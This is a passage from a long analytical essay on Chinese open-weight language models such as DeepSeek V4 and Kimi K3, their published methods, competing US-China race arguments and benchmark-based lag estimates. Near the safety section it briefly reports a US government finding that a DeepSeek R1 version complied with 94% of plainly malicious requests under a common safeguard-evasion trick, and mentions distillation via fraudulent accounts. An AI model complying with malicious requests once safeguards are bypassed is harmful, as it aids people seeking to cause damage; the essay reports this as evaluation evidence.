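All five send each token to a few of many small experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) places DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 in the same main line of design, though they differ in how they balance the load across experts and whether some experts process every token.

Some of the similarity comes from direct borrowing. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes its architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. K3 keeps DeepSeek's latent attention in 24 of its 93 layers, with the same 576 numbers per token. It also modifies DeepSeek's load balancing. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, explains that DeepSeek's adjustment is the same size however overloaded an expert is, so with nearly 900 experts it either overshoots or takes too long. Moonshot's version calculates the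 bias each expert needs from the scores in the latest batch.

DeepSeek has borrowed in return. It trained V3 with AdamW, a long-established optimizer, which is the procedure that turns errors into changes in the weights. In 2024 an American researcher, Keller Jordan, published an alternative called Muon. Moonshot showed that Muon worked on larger models and used it to train K2, with a fix for its instabilities. DeepSeek then adopted Muon for most of V4's weights and cited both Jordan and Moonshot. V4 also limits the range of certain values inside the experts. DeepSeek credits this technique to OpenAI, which had used it in its open-weight gpt-oss models. Chinese labs therefore use even the few details that American companies publish about their weaker models.

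The newest models differ most in how they handle long texts. V4 merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge every four tokens and then use only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge every 128 and use them all. With a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model needed. Most of K3's layers use "linear attention", which has no growing cache. Each head keeps a single grid of 128 × 128 numbers and updates it with every token, partly erasing older content. A fixed grid can't store every detail of a long text, so K3 has a layer of latent attention after every three linear ones. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes this layout from K3's configuration file and finds nearly the same proportion in Moonshot's earlier test model, which was 58 times smaller.

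The labs' post-training methods have also converged. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist versions of V4, in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then combined them into a single student model. It trained the student on the student's own answers, to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist would have given to each token. Moonshot did something similar for K3 with nine specialists, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The specialists were the labs' own models, so this practice is separate from the dispute over copying American ones.

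### What an outside team could reproduce

V4's report is detailed enough to go through part by part. The table is based on a hypothetical well-funded team that wants to rebuild V4-Pro from scratch.

| Part | What DeepSeek published | Could the team reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Every dimension, and the weights | Yes |
| Main training run | 33 trillion tokens, learning rates, batch sizes, text lengths | Nearly. The length of one early stage is missing |
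| Fixes for instability | Two techniques, one with exact limits | Partly. The other lacks a key setting |
| Pre-training data | Broad categories and a few filtering rules | No |
| Reinforcement learning | The algorithm and the kinds of reward | The algorithm, but not the tasks |
| Combining the specialists | The formula | Partly. The weight given to each specialist is missing |
| Failed experiments | Scattered remarks | No |

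The report's most useful passage is on instability. During training the loss sometimes jumped, and going back to an earlier checkpoint didn't stop it from happening again. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Its remedy was to have the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the weights. This slows training by about 20%, so the software turns it on only for a while after a jump. DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why this works. A company that kept its methods secret would have good reason to hide this technique, since a rival might spend weeks finding it.

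DeepSeek discloses much less about its training data. It lists web pages, code, mathematics, long documents and several languages, with an emphasis on scientific papers, but doesn't give sources or proportions. OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-3's data in 2020.

Reinforcement learning environments are a similar gap, and perhaps a more important one. To train a model as an agent, a developer needs many tasks that a computer can mark, such as fixing a faulty program so that it passes its tests. DeepSeek describes the platform that runs these tasks, which handles hundreds of thousands of isolated virtual computers at once, but it does not supply the tasks or the marking guides. Another company could eventually build an equivalent platform, but what the model learns depends on the tasks.

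V4's table of contents lists no section on failures like the one in the first R1 paper. DeepSeek mentions in passing that an earlier form of its layer connections was unstable, and that a less resource-intensive way to combine the specialists was often unstable too. Readers can't tell how many other ideas DeepSeek tried and dropped.

Tim Rots, a programmer, has attempted something like this with K3. Rots's code repository, *Kimi K3*, rebuilds the model's design from Moonshot's report. This version has 2.778 trillion weights, 104.1 billion of them active, compared with 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion in the report. Rots had to choose nine settings that the report left out. Rots has trained only a tiny version, with 20 million weights, and rules out reproducing any of K3's test scores because Moonshot's training data and in-house tests are private.

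Moonshot published more code than most developers. In *Kimi K3*, Diogenes counts six repositories under permissive licences, including the attention software and the platform for running agents in virtual machines. The weights have a more restrictive licence.

### Why these companies publish

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained the policy in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated. Liang argued that secrecy gives only a temporary lead and that a company's lasting advantage lies in its staff and what they learn together. He said a company loses little by publishing and engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". The argument that publishing helps recruitment is believable, because a young company that can't match American salaries can still offer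 researchers their names on a famous paper. Still, founders have reason to describe their motives favorably.

Chinese labs also have commercial reasons to release their weights. Many foreign customers won't send their data to a service in China. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices the following month. Open weights avoid this problem because a customer can run the model on its own machines or rent it from a host it trusts. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 on their clouds within days of DeepSeek's app reaching the top of Apple's US download chart.

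Developers also lose fewer sales by releasing weights than one might expect, because the largest models are so hard to run. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips working closely together. Most customers will therefore rent the model, and Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after the launch because it lacked computing power. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its model loses less when other hosts take some of the demand.

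Outside engineers also help improve the product. Moonshot worked with the maintainers of widely used open-source software to prepare K3, so that other companies could run it efficiently from the start. Another benefit is official approval. Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, carried on the city government's website, presents K3 as a local achievement.

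### Who uses the models

The release strategy has won users abroad. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, reports that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025. American developers accounted for just under 16%, the first time that China had led. Download counts are a crude measure, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and small models dominate the totals. They are weak evidence of who uses the trillion-weight models.

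Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The next month, AI Singapore, a government-backed programme that had previously built on models from Meta and Google, chose a Qwen model as the base for its Southeast Asian language model. Developers in China also build on each other's weights. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes using Huawei's Ascend chips to further train all the weights in DeepSeek's V4 models.

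### Whether open weights amount to open methods

Critics of the optimistic view accept most of these facts but deny that they show openness about methods. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that Moonshot released K3's weights and code but not its datasets, so nobody could repeat the whole process from scratch. The low scores of DeepSeek and Alibaba on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fit this complaint. A sceptic could add that the reports are also advertising. Moonshot, for example, says that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2 did, and attributes the gain to the new architecture and "refined training and data recipes". Outsiders can study the architecture, but they can't tell how much of the gain came from the private recipes.

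The reply is that competitors don't need to repeat the whole process. Moonshot built K2 on DeepSeek's architecture with its own data, and DeepSeek trained V4 with an optimizer that Moonshot had shown to work at scale. Neither company had the other's datasets, but both avoided expensive experiments. A report like V4's gives a rival with its own engineers and data much of what it would want to know.

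I'd weigh the two sides differently for different readers.

The objection is strongest for a university group or a small company, which can't assemble 30 trillion tokens of text or thousands of agent tasks and so can only adapt the finished model. It is weaker for the handful of companies that can afford a frontier training run, but it may be getting stronger for them too. R1's reinforcement learning needed little more than questions with checkable answers, which are fairly easy to collect. Training agents takes large sets of purpose-built tasks, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has released its own.

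## Three views of what secrecy means for the US-China race

DeepSeek's reports let a rival copy its networks but not its data or its training tasks. Whether withholding these affects the balance between the United States and China depends on what the trailing country lacks. Some American writers think it lacks know-how, and they want the leading companies to guard theirs as closely as weapons designs. Others think a shortage of chips matters more, because a country without enough of them can't make full use of what it reads or steals. A third group expects any lead in know-how or chips to be brief, and cares more about how cheaply and widely each country uses AI.

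### Secret methods as a national asset

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, published the book-length essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual job as well as a skilled person, could arrive around 2027 and lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Much of the urgency in his argument depends on this timeline. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the timeline rests on assumptions that need closer scrutiny.

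In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner distinguished between stealing a model's weights and stealing the "algorithmic secrets" behind it. He thought the theft of GPT-4's weights would do little for China. In the short run he worried more about methods, because a lab can use a good method in every later training run. He therefore wanted the labs to protect their methods years before their weights needed the same security.

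Aschenbrenner based his estimate of the secrets' value on the rate of algorithmic progress, which he put at about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, each year's new methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2. Chinese labs that learned none of these methods would need clusters 10 times larger to keep up after two years, and 100 times larger after four. He guessed that American export controls had raised Chinese labs' computing costs only about threefold. The calculation depends on Chinese researchers not finding equivalent methods themselves in the meantime. He considered that a reasonable assumption in 2024 because Western labs had made all the recent breakthroughs he considered important.

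Labs were running short of text to train on, and he also expected extra compute to stop helping once they hit this "data wall". They were trying to get past it with reinforcement learning and text generated by models. He argued that a country that didn't find or steal the solution would be stuck, however many chips it had. Now that the leading labs had stopped publishing, he expected their models to pull well ahead of open ones.

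According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He cited the US indictment of a Google engineer who had copied confidential code into Apple's Notes app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He predicted that without much better security, key breakthroughs for AGI would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

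Aschenbrenner believed the labs could keep their secrets if they tried. Only a few dozen people at a lab need to know exactly how a breakthrough works, and the company could vet and monitor them. Trading firms such as Jane Street keep their secrets, even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. He thought companies would need the government's help against a determined state, with data centers cut off from outside networks, security clearances for researchers, and rules requiring several people to approve any code before it runs.

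Aschenbrenner expected two objections. The first was that security would slow research. If it slowed a lab by 10%, no company would want to accept that alone, but he argued that the country would be better off keeping 90% of its progress than losing all of it to theft. The second was that stolen recipes are useless without practical skill. He replied that Chinese labs already have the skill to manage large training runs, and that someone could pass on the recipe in a one-hour call. That reply also weakens his case for secrecy, because information that can be passed on so quickly is hard to contain.

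Aschenbrenner's favorite precedent is from 1940, when Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Leo Szilard eventually persuaded Fermi not to publish. Early the next year, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. With no American figure to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake. Fermi's secrecy helped only because Bothe happened to get the measurement wrong.

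Aschenbrenner supported chip controls but didn't expect them to hold China back for long. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that China could build good AI chips with the older manufacturing process it already had, and that electric power would limit the largest clusters more than chips would. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He thought China's route to parity was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms", and that the United States had a better chance of stopping the theft than the building.

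Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, doubted this in a conversation published there as *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. He cited Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that let the Chinese government listen to Americans' phone calls, as a sign that no organisation can keep all its secrets from China indefinitely. He also said that security clearances would deter foreign researchers, including the many Chinese ones in American labs, and that restricting what teams share would stop people from learning from each other. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, agreed that fully classified research would be slower, but thought companies could do a good deal to protect their work with little downside. He called the current arrangement "the worst of both worlds", since honest American researchers couldn't read the labs' work while hackers still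 could.

### Chips as the deciding factor

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, makes nearly the opposite assumptions. Its members think that methods will leak whatever the labs do and that the United States can restrict chips effectively, at least for some years. They are best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which Chinese spies steal both American methods and finished model weights, but China still stays three to six months behind through 2028.

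AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* attributes the short forecast lag to how each country divides its chips. The group estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expected little change through 2027. But neither country puts all its chips into one project. In the scenario, the Chinese government gathers 10% of the world's supply into a single national effort, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. The American company therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as its Chinese rival, despite the fivefold national advantage.

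In this argument, methods give neither country an advantage because everyone copies everyone. A company can learn about a competitor's model by using it, by reading the model card and papers, and by hiring the people who built it. The group expected both governments to tighten security, but thought extreme measures would backfire because many researchers would quit if the government moved them to a military base and took away their phones.

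China might still invent better methods than the United States, since it graduates about twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project replied that developing new ideas takes experiments, which require chips. In its model of AI research done by AI systems, making the workforce 1,000 times larger and every researcher as good as the best humans speeds up progress only 25-fold. It concluded that having two to four times as much talent would make hardly any difference.

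This conclusion is stronger than the number behind it supports. If the speed of progress rose as a constant power of the workforce, the exponent would be about 0.47, and four times as much talent would make progress nearly twice as fast. The effect of numbers alone could be smaller, because the researchers in the model are also better than ordinary ones. Even so, the calculation supports a less than proportional effect more clearly than a negligible one.

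The forecast also depends heavily on when the most important advances in AI come. The AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s, or by the late 2030s if the United States enforced strict controls on manufacturing equipment. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if those advances come in the 2030s.

Heim's version of the argument holds even if Chinese models catch up. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that China would probably match American models that year and argued that this would matter less than people feared. A country with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products, sell them cheaply or test many new designs. Similarly, Chinese companies can set aside enough chips for one impressive model and still lack the chips to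 serve everyone who wants to use it.

He asked readers to think of AI systems as employees. With ten times as much compute, the American economy could run about ten times as many of them, in drug discovery, logistics and AI research itself. On ChinaTalk he added that a chip shortage compounds, because a company with fewer chips serves fewer customers, so it earns less money, collects less data and has less to spend on chips for its next model.

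A Chinese model at the top of a leaderboard is therefore not evidence against Heim's view. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3, which is better evidence and supports his view.

In May 2026 Anthropic argued in a policy paper, *2028*, that improvements in methods are "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Labs need chips to run the experiments that reveal new methods, and each new method gets more out of the chips. Anthropic expects this feedback to strengthen as models do more of the research on their successors.

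The paper describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centers and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done none of this and leads by only a few months. Anthropic worries more about leaks than the AI Futures Project does. It says Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers, which it calls industrial espionage.

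Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the policies it proposes, which include explicitly outlawing distillation attacks, tightening chip controls and promoting exports of American AI. It sells closed models that compete with much cheaper Chinese ones, and it has accused several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. This interest is a reason to check its claims about distillation with particular care. Its argument about chips has more independent support, since Heim and the AI Futures Project reached similar conclusions and neither sells models.

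Scott Alexander, a supporter of this view who helped write *AI 2027*, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the American advantage in compute carries over to models, but conceded that China is most likely to dominate in applications.

### Efficiency and wide use

The claim that applications matter most is older than DeepSeek's success. In 2023, ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* summarised an essay written with Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. The essay argues that methods spread through papers, hiring and theft, and that the gap in software could vanish if the best models are open. It argues that chips also spread, through smuggling, rented servers abroad and Chinese manufacturing, so the lasting advantage goes to the country that uses AI throughout its economy.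 In the late 19th century, for example, Germany led the United States in chemical inventions, but the United States trained more chemical engineers and applied European breakthroughs to more industries.

The argument's step about chips has held up worst. According to the newsletter, China was a year or two away from chips that could roughly compete with Nvidia's. More than two years later, Chan (2026), in testimony to a US House committee, still expected individual Chinese chips to remain significantly behind.

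Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, accepts much of the argument about chips. He told the committee that if only compute and a race to AGI mattered, the United States would hold the decisive advantage. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But he believes Chinese policymakers mostly have other goals, and he described China as running "several different AI races", in model efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots and self-driving vehicles.

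Chinese labs work on efficiency partly because their resources are scarce. Chan pointed to mixture-of-experts designs, forms of attention that need less computation, and quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision. Moonshot built one version of Kimi K2 to work with four-bit weights, which take up a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones. American labs use such methods too, but Chan argued that Chinese labs make them more central to their research because they have to.

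Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, takes the argument furthest in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society. He argues that models are becoming a commodity, and that once they are cheap and plentiful, a country gains more from using them well than from making the best one. He says that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 scored within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. He adds that developers have built more than 180,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, has passed 100 million daily users.

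Graylin applies the same reasoning to war. An army needs models that its staff have tested, certified and built into their procedures. He says that American certification can take more than a year, and cites reports that planners of recent operations in Iran used a Claude model that was 20 months old. A lead of a few months over China would be of little use to a military that takes longer than that to adopt a model.

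Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agrees that adoption is slow but doubts that China is good at it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* responds to Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military AI capability within weeks. It draws on Ding's research into more than ten general-purpose technologies, which took decades to spread through economies and armies. Electricity, for example, changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. He and Graylin therefore disagree about which country benefits if adoption matters most. The numbers of downloads and chatbot users support Graylin, but they don't measure how much businesses have changed the way they work.

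The Chinese government presents openness as a matter of principle. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, and criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). A month earlier, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not belong to major countries (Xinhua, *AI not owned by major countries*, 2026). *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), a commentary from the same state news agency, accuses some American companies of using closed models to protect monopolies. It compares a country that builds on open Chinese models to someone who owns a house rather than renting a room in another person's walled garden.

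China also has a strategic motive for openness. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Beijing uses "open source" and "inclusive AI" to argue for its own vision of global governance. Official statements are therefore better evidence of what China wants other countries to believe than of what its companies will release.

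In his 2024 interview, quoted in UTS (2025), Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek dismissed secrecy as a temporary advantage and gave OpenAI as his example. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. China's best-known opponent of secrecy therefore agrees with Heim and Anthropic that limited access to chips was holding DeepSeek back.

### What a lead would be worth for safety

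Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both argue that a longer American lead would make AI safer. Aschenbrenner says developers may need to stop for six months just as their systems become dangerous, or move much of their compute from improving models to checking that people can control them. He argues that a country two years ahead can do this and keep its lead, but that a rival would overtake a country only two months ahead.

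Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be too fragile to replace a lead. The Soviet Union and the United States could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, and neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' advantage in AI were decisive, either country could win with a secret crash program, and each would suspect the other of running one. He would therefore have the United States establish a clear lead first, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs in exchange for accepting safety rules.

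Anthropic also points out that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. It cites a US government center's finding that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that a Chinese lead would be riskier, but they don't show that American companies would use a longer lead to slow down. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also compete with each other, so being far ahead of China would not give any of them time to spare.

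Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race more dangerous, but the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* explains why he changed his mind. In April 2025, he estimated that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and he expected them to hide AGI for longer. A few dozen employees would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide whether to listen to them. These people would have strong incentives to believe that everything was fine. Secrecy might not even keep the work hidden from the rival, since the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress more successfully than from Stalin.

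He proposes that companies report what their most capable internal systems can do, publish their argument that the systems are safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access for testing. None of this requires a company to publish its training methods or weights, so a lab could follow most of his advice and Aschenbrenner's at once. Their advice conflicts on access, because thousands of outside testers would give spies and distillers many more chances to reach a company's best models.

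Ding doubts that a large American lead would be safer. He cites a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which each team has a capability c and chooses a level of caution s. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution makes a team less likely to win. Ding quotes a finding that adding teams can raise or lower the danger, depending on how much capability matters. But that finding is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead. When teams in the model know each other's capabilities, a bigger lead allows the winner to be more careful, which supports Aschenbrenner. Teams in the model also take more risks when they know more about each other, which favors secrecy about capabilities. The model is very simple and leaves out the outside scrutiny that Kokotajlo cares about.

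Secrecy and chip controls may also make the two governments trust each other less. Ding warns that tighter controls would undermine cooperation on safety, especially if the two countries wanted to use devices built into chips to verify an agreement. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, has urged the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI. But some cooperation has continued despite the controls. According to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), Xie said the two governments held their first AI dialogue during Xi's visit in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

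### Whether there is a single race

Graylin thinks the AI race has no single course, finish line or winner. He distinguishes a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race built on secrecy and denial, an innovation race that many can win, and a platform race to attract users and developers, which never ends. In his view, Washington is preparing for the simple race and the arms race, while China increasingly competes in the other two. He doubts that reaching AGI would give anyone a permanent advantage, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

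Graylin describes the US-China competition as a Stag Hunt, a standard example from game theory, rather than a race. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. He compares superintelligence to the stag and everyday uses of AI to the hares, and says the United States is hunting the stag alone. He wants both countries to pursue everyday uses first and approach superintelligence together later. The comparison assumes that neither country can reach superintelligence alone, so it doesn't rebut Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project, who believe that one of them can.

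Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. It is still concerned about falling behind, because a lead can be valuable without being final. If AI systems speed up AI research, a lab that is slightly ahead will get better research tools first and may extend its lead. But if methods and models spread quickly, its rivals will keep catching up, as Graylin expects. The disagreement over the word "race" is therefore largely about whether leads grow or shrink.

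Ding is sceptical of the deadlines too. He complains that people in AI governance have been saying since 2017 that AGI is two years away. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, he argues, chip controls look less attractive, because China has time to build its own industry. The AI Futures Project also links the value of chip controls to timing, but expects the crucial years to be 2027 and 2028.

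People on several sides of this debate have money and careers at stake. Graylin points out that AI labs and their investors are the loudest supporters of the race story, and that they benefit from lighter regulation and more public funding. Aschenbrenner went on to start an investment firm focused on AGI, and Graylin has spent decades helping American companies do business in China. Their interests are a reason to check their factual claims, several of which conflict.

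| Question | Secret methods decide | Chips decide | Efficiency and wide use decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far behind are Chinese models? | The lag could grow to years if American labs protect their methods | Three to six months through 2028, according to the AI Futures Project. Anthropic thinks 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028 | Graylin says two to three months, too little to matter much |
| How fast do methods spread? | Quickly, because security is poor, but labs could prevent it | Quickly, and security can only slow it. Anthropic wants to block distillation | Quickly, whatever the labs do |
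| Do methods or compute drive progress? | Methods account for at least half of it, according to Aschenbrenner | Mostly compute, which also limits the discovery of new methods | Efficient methods can partly make up for a shortage of compute |
| Can China get enough chips? | Probably, by mass-producing older designs | Not before the 2030s, if the United States enforces its controls | Chan says controls slow China now but may speed up its chip industry later |
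| Will open release at the frontier continue? | Open models will fall behind because the leaders no longer publish | Anthropic says Chinese labs are already keeping their best models private | Beijing says it supports open source, but Schaefer expects stricter rules on releases |

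## How far Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier

In 2026, estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones ranged from a few weeks to about eight months. The models improved during the year, but much of the spread comes from differences in which tests analysts use and how they convert scores into months. Writers also confuse the gap between open-weight and closed models with the gap between Chinese and American models.

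The gap between Chinese and American models is usually similar to the gap between open and closed models because, as Epoch AI notes, nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The two gaps diverged in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Epoch AI rated its largest version level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap between open and closed models disappeared for about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini. Chinese models were at least four months behind American ones throughout that time. The gaps would diverge again if Chinese labs kept their best models private or an American company released the weights of its best models.

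### How scores become months

A lag in months usually means how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. To compare general ability, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. As the analyst scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Epoch estimates how much ability a model needs to score 50% on each benchmark and how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch then gives each model the ability score that best fits all its results. It fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

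In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the frontier by about three months on average since 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 ECI points. It found a longer lag for Chinese models, which have been an average of seven months behind US models since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The 14-month gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4.

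It seems odd that open models should be four months behind and Chinese models seven, when they are largely the same models. The rules for matching scores explain much of the difference. On May 28, 2026, the last day of Epoch's 2026 comparison, the best open model was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. The best closed one was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4. The lag on that day depends on the rule:

| Rule | Comparison | Lag |
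|---|---|---|
| K2.6 must score at least as high as the old leader | The frontier passed K2.6's score on November 18, 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro | 6.3 months |
| A statistical tie is enough | GPT-5.2 Pro, with 154.2 points, led until February 5, 2026 | 3.7 months |
| Divide the points by the frontier's usual pace | 7.8 points at 14 points a year | 6.6 months |

Epoch's four-month average uses the tie rule. Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. It counts an open model as level with an older leader if the open model outscores that leader in at least 5% of these trials. The table is based on the assumption that K2.6 meets this threshold against GPT-5.2 Pro but not against the next leader, which would fit Epoch's average.

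The third rule uses the long-run trend to convert the score gap into months. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the average gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 × 12). Most of the difference between four months and seven comes from counting a tie as catching up. Epoch reports that its own average rises to six months if an open model has to beat the old leader's score.

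The tie rule favors trailing models, because noisier scores produce more ties and therefore shorter lags. Six to seven months is a better central estimate for open models in spring 2026. It also fits the seven-month average for Chinese models, which Epoch calculated by treating scores as equal only if they were within one point. The trend rule also has a weakness, because its estimates depend on the pace of progress. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year, so an 8-point gap would have meant a lag of 16 months.

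The increase in Epoch's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Epoch averaged the gap over levels of capability since 2023 for the October figure, but over the days of 2026 for the May figure. The October figure's 90% interval, 1.1 to 5.3 months, also included four months.

### The US government's tests

CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. It used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task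 with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI found the values that best fit all the results, giving each field equal weight. On its published scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

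Epoch AI's index supports CAISI's finding on V4 Pro. In Epoch's September data, V4 Pro has 149.2 points, just below GPT-5's 150. Epoch's four-month gap and CAISI's eight-month gap are compatible because Epoch used the lenient tie rule and measured whichever open model was best on each day, and K2.6 scored higher than V4 Pro.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. That is a lag of about six months. The scores on individual tests vary much more than the overall estimates:

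| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | – | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security challenges) | Public | 32% | 39% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | Public | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
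| OTIS-AIME 2025 (advanced school mathematics) | Public | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The mathematics and science tests are a poor measure of the lag because all three models score close to full marks. A newspaper could report near-parity or a wide gap, depending on whether it used the bottom or the top half of the table.

CAISI's reliance on private tests leaves room for doubt, because outsiders can't inspect PortBench to check that it is fair to open models. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on results. That would rule out picking tests afterwards to make DeepSeek look bad, but benchmarks chosen in advance can still favor one kind of model. CAISI is also part of the US government, which has a stake in the result.

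Still, other evidence makes deliberate bias an unlikely explanation. V4 Pro also trails badly on ARC-AGI-2, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation wrote, and on the security challenges, which are public. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and reproduced some of the developers' published scores. For the mathematics tests, it used Z.ai's prompt, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower.

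### Training for the test

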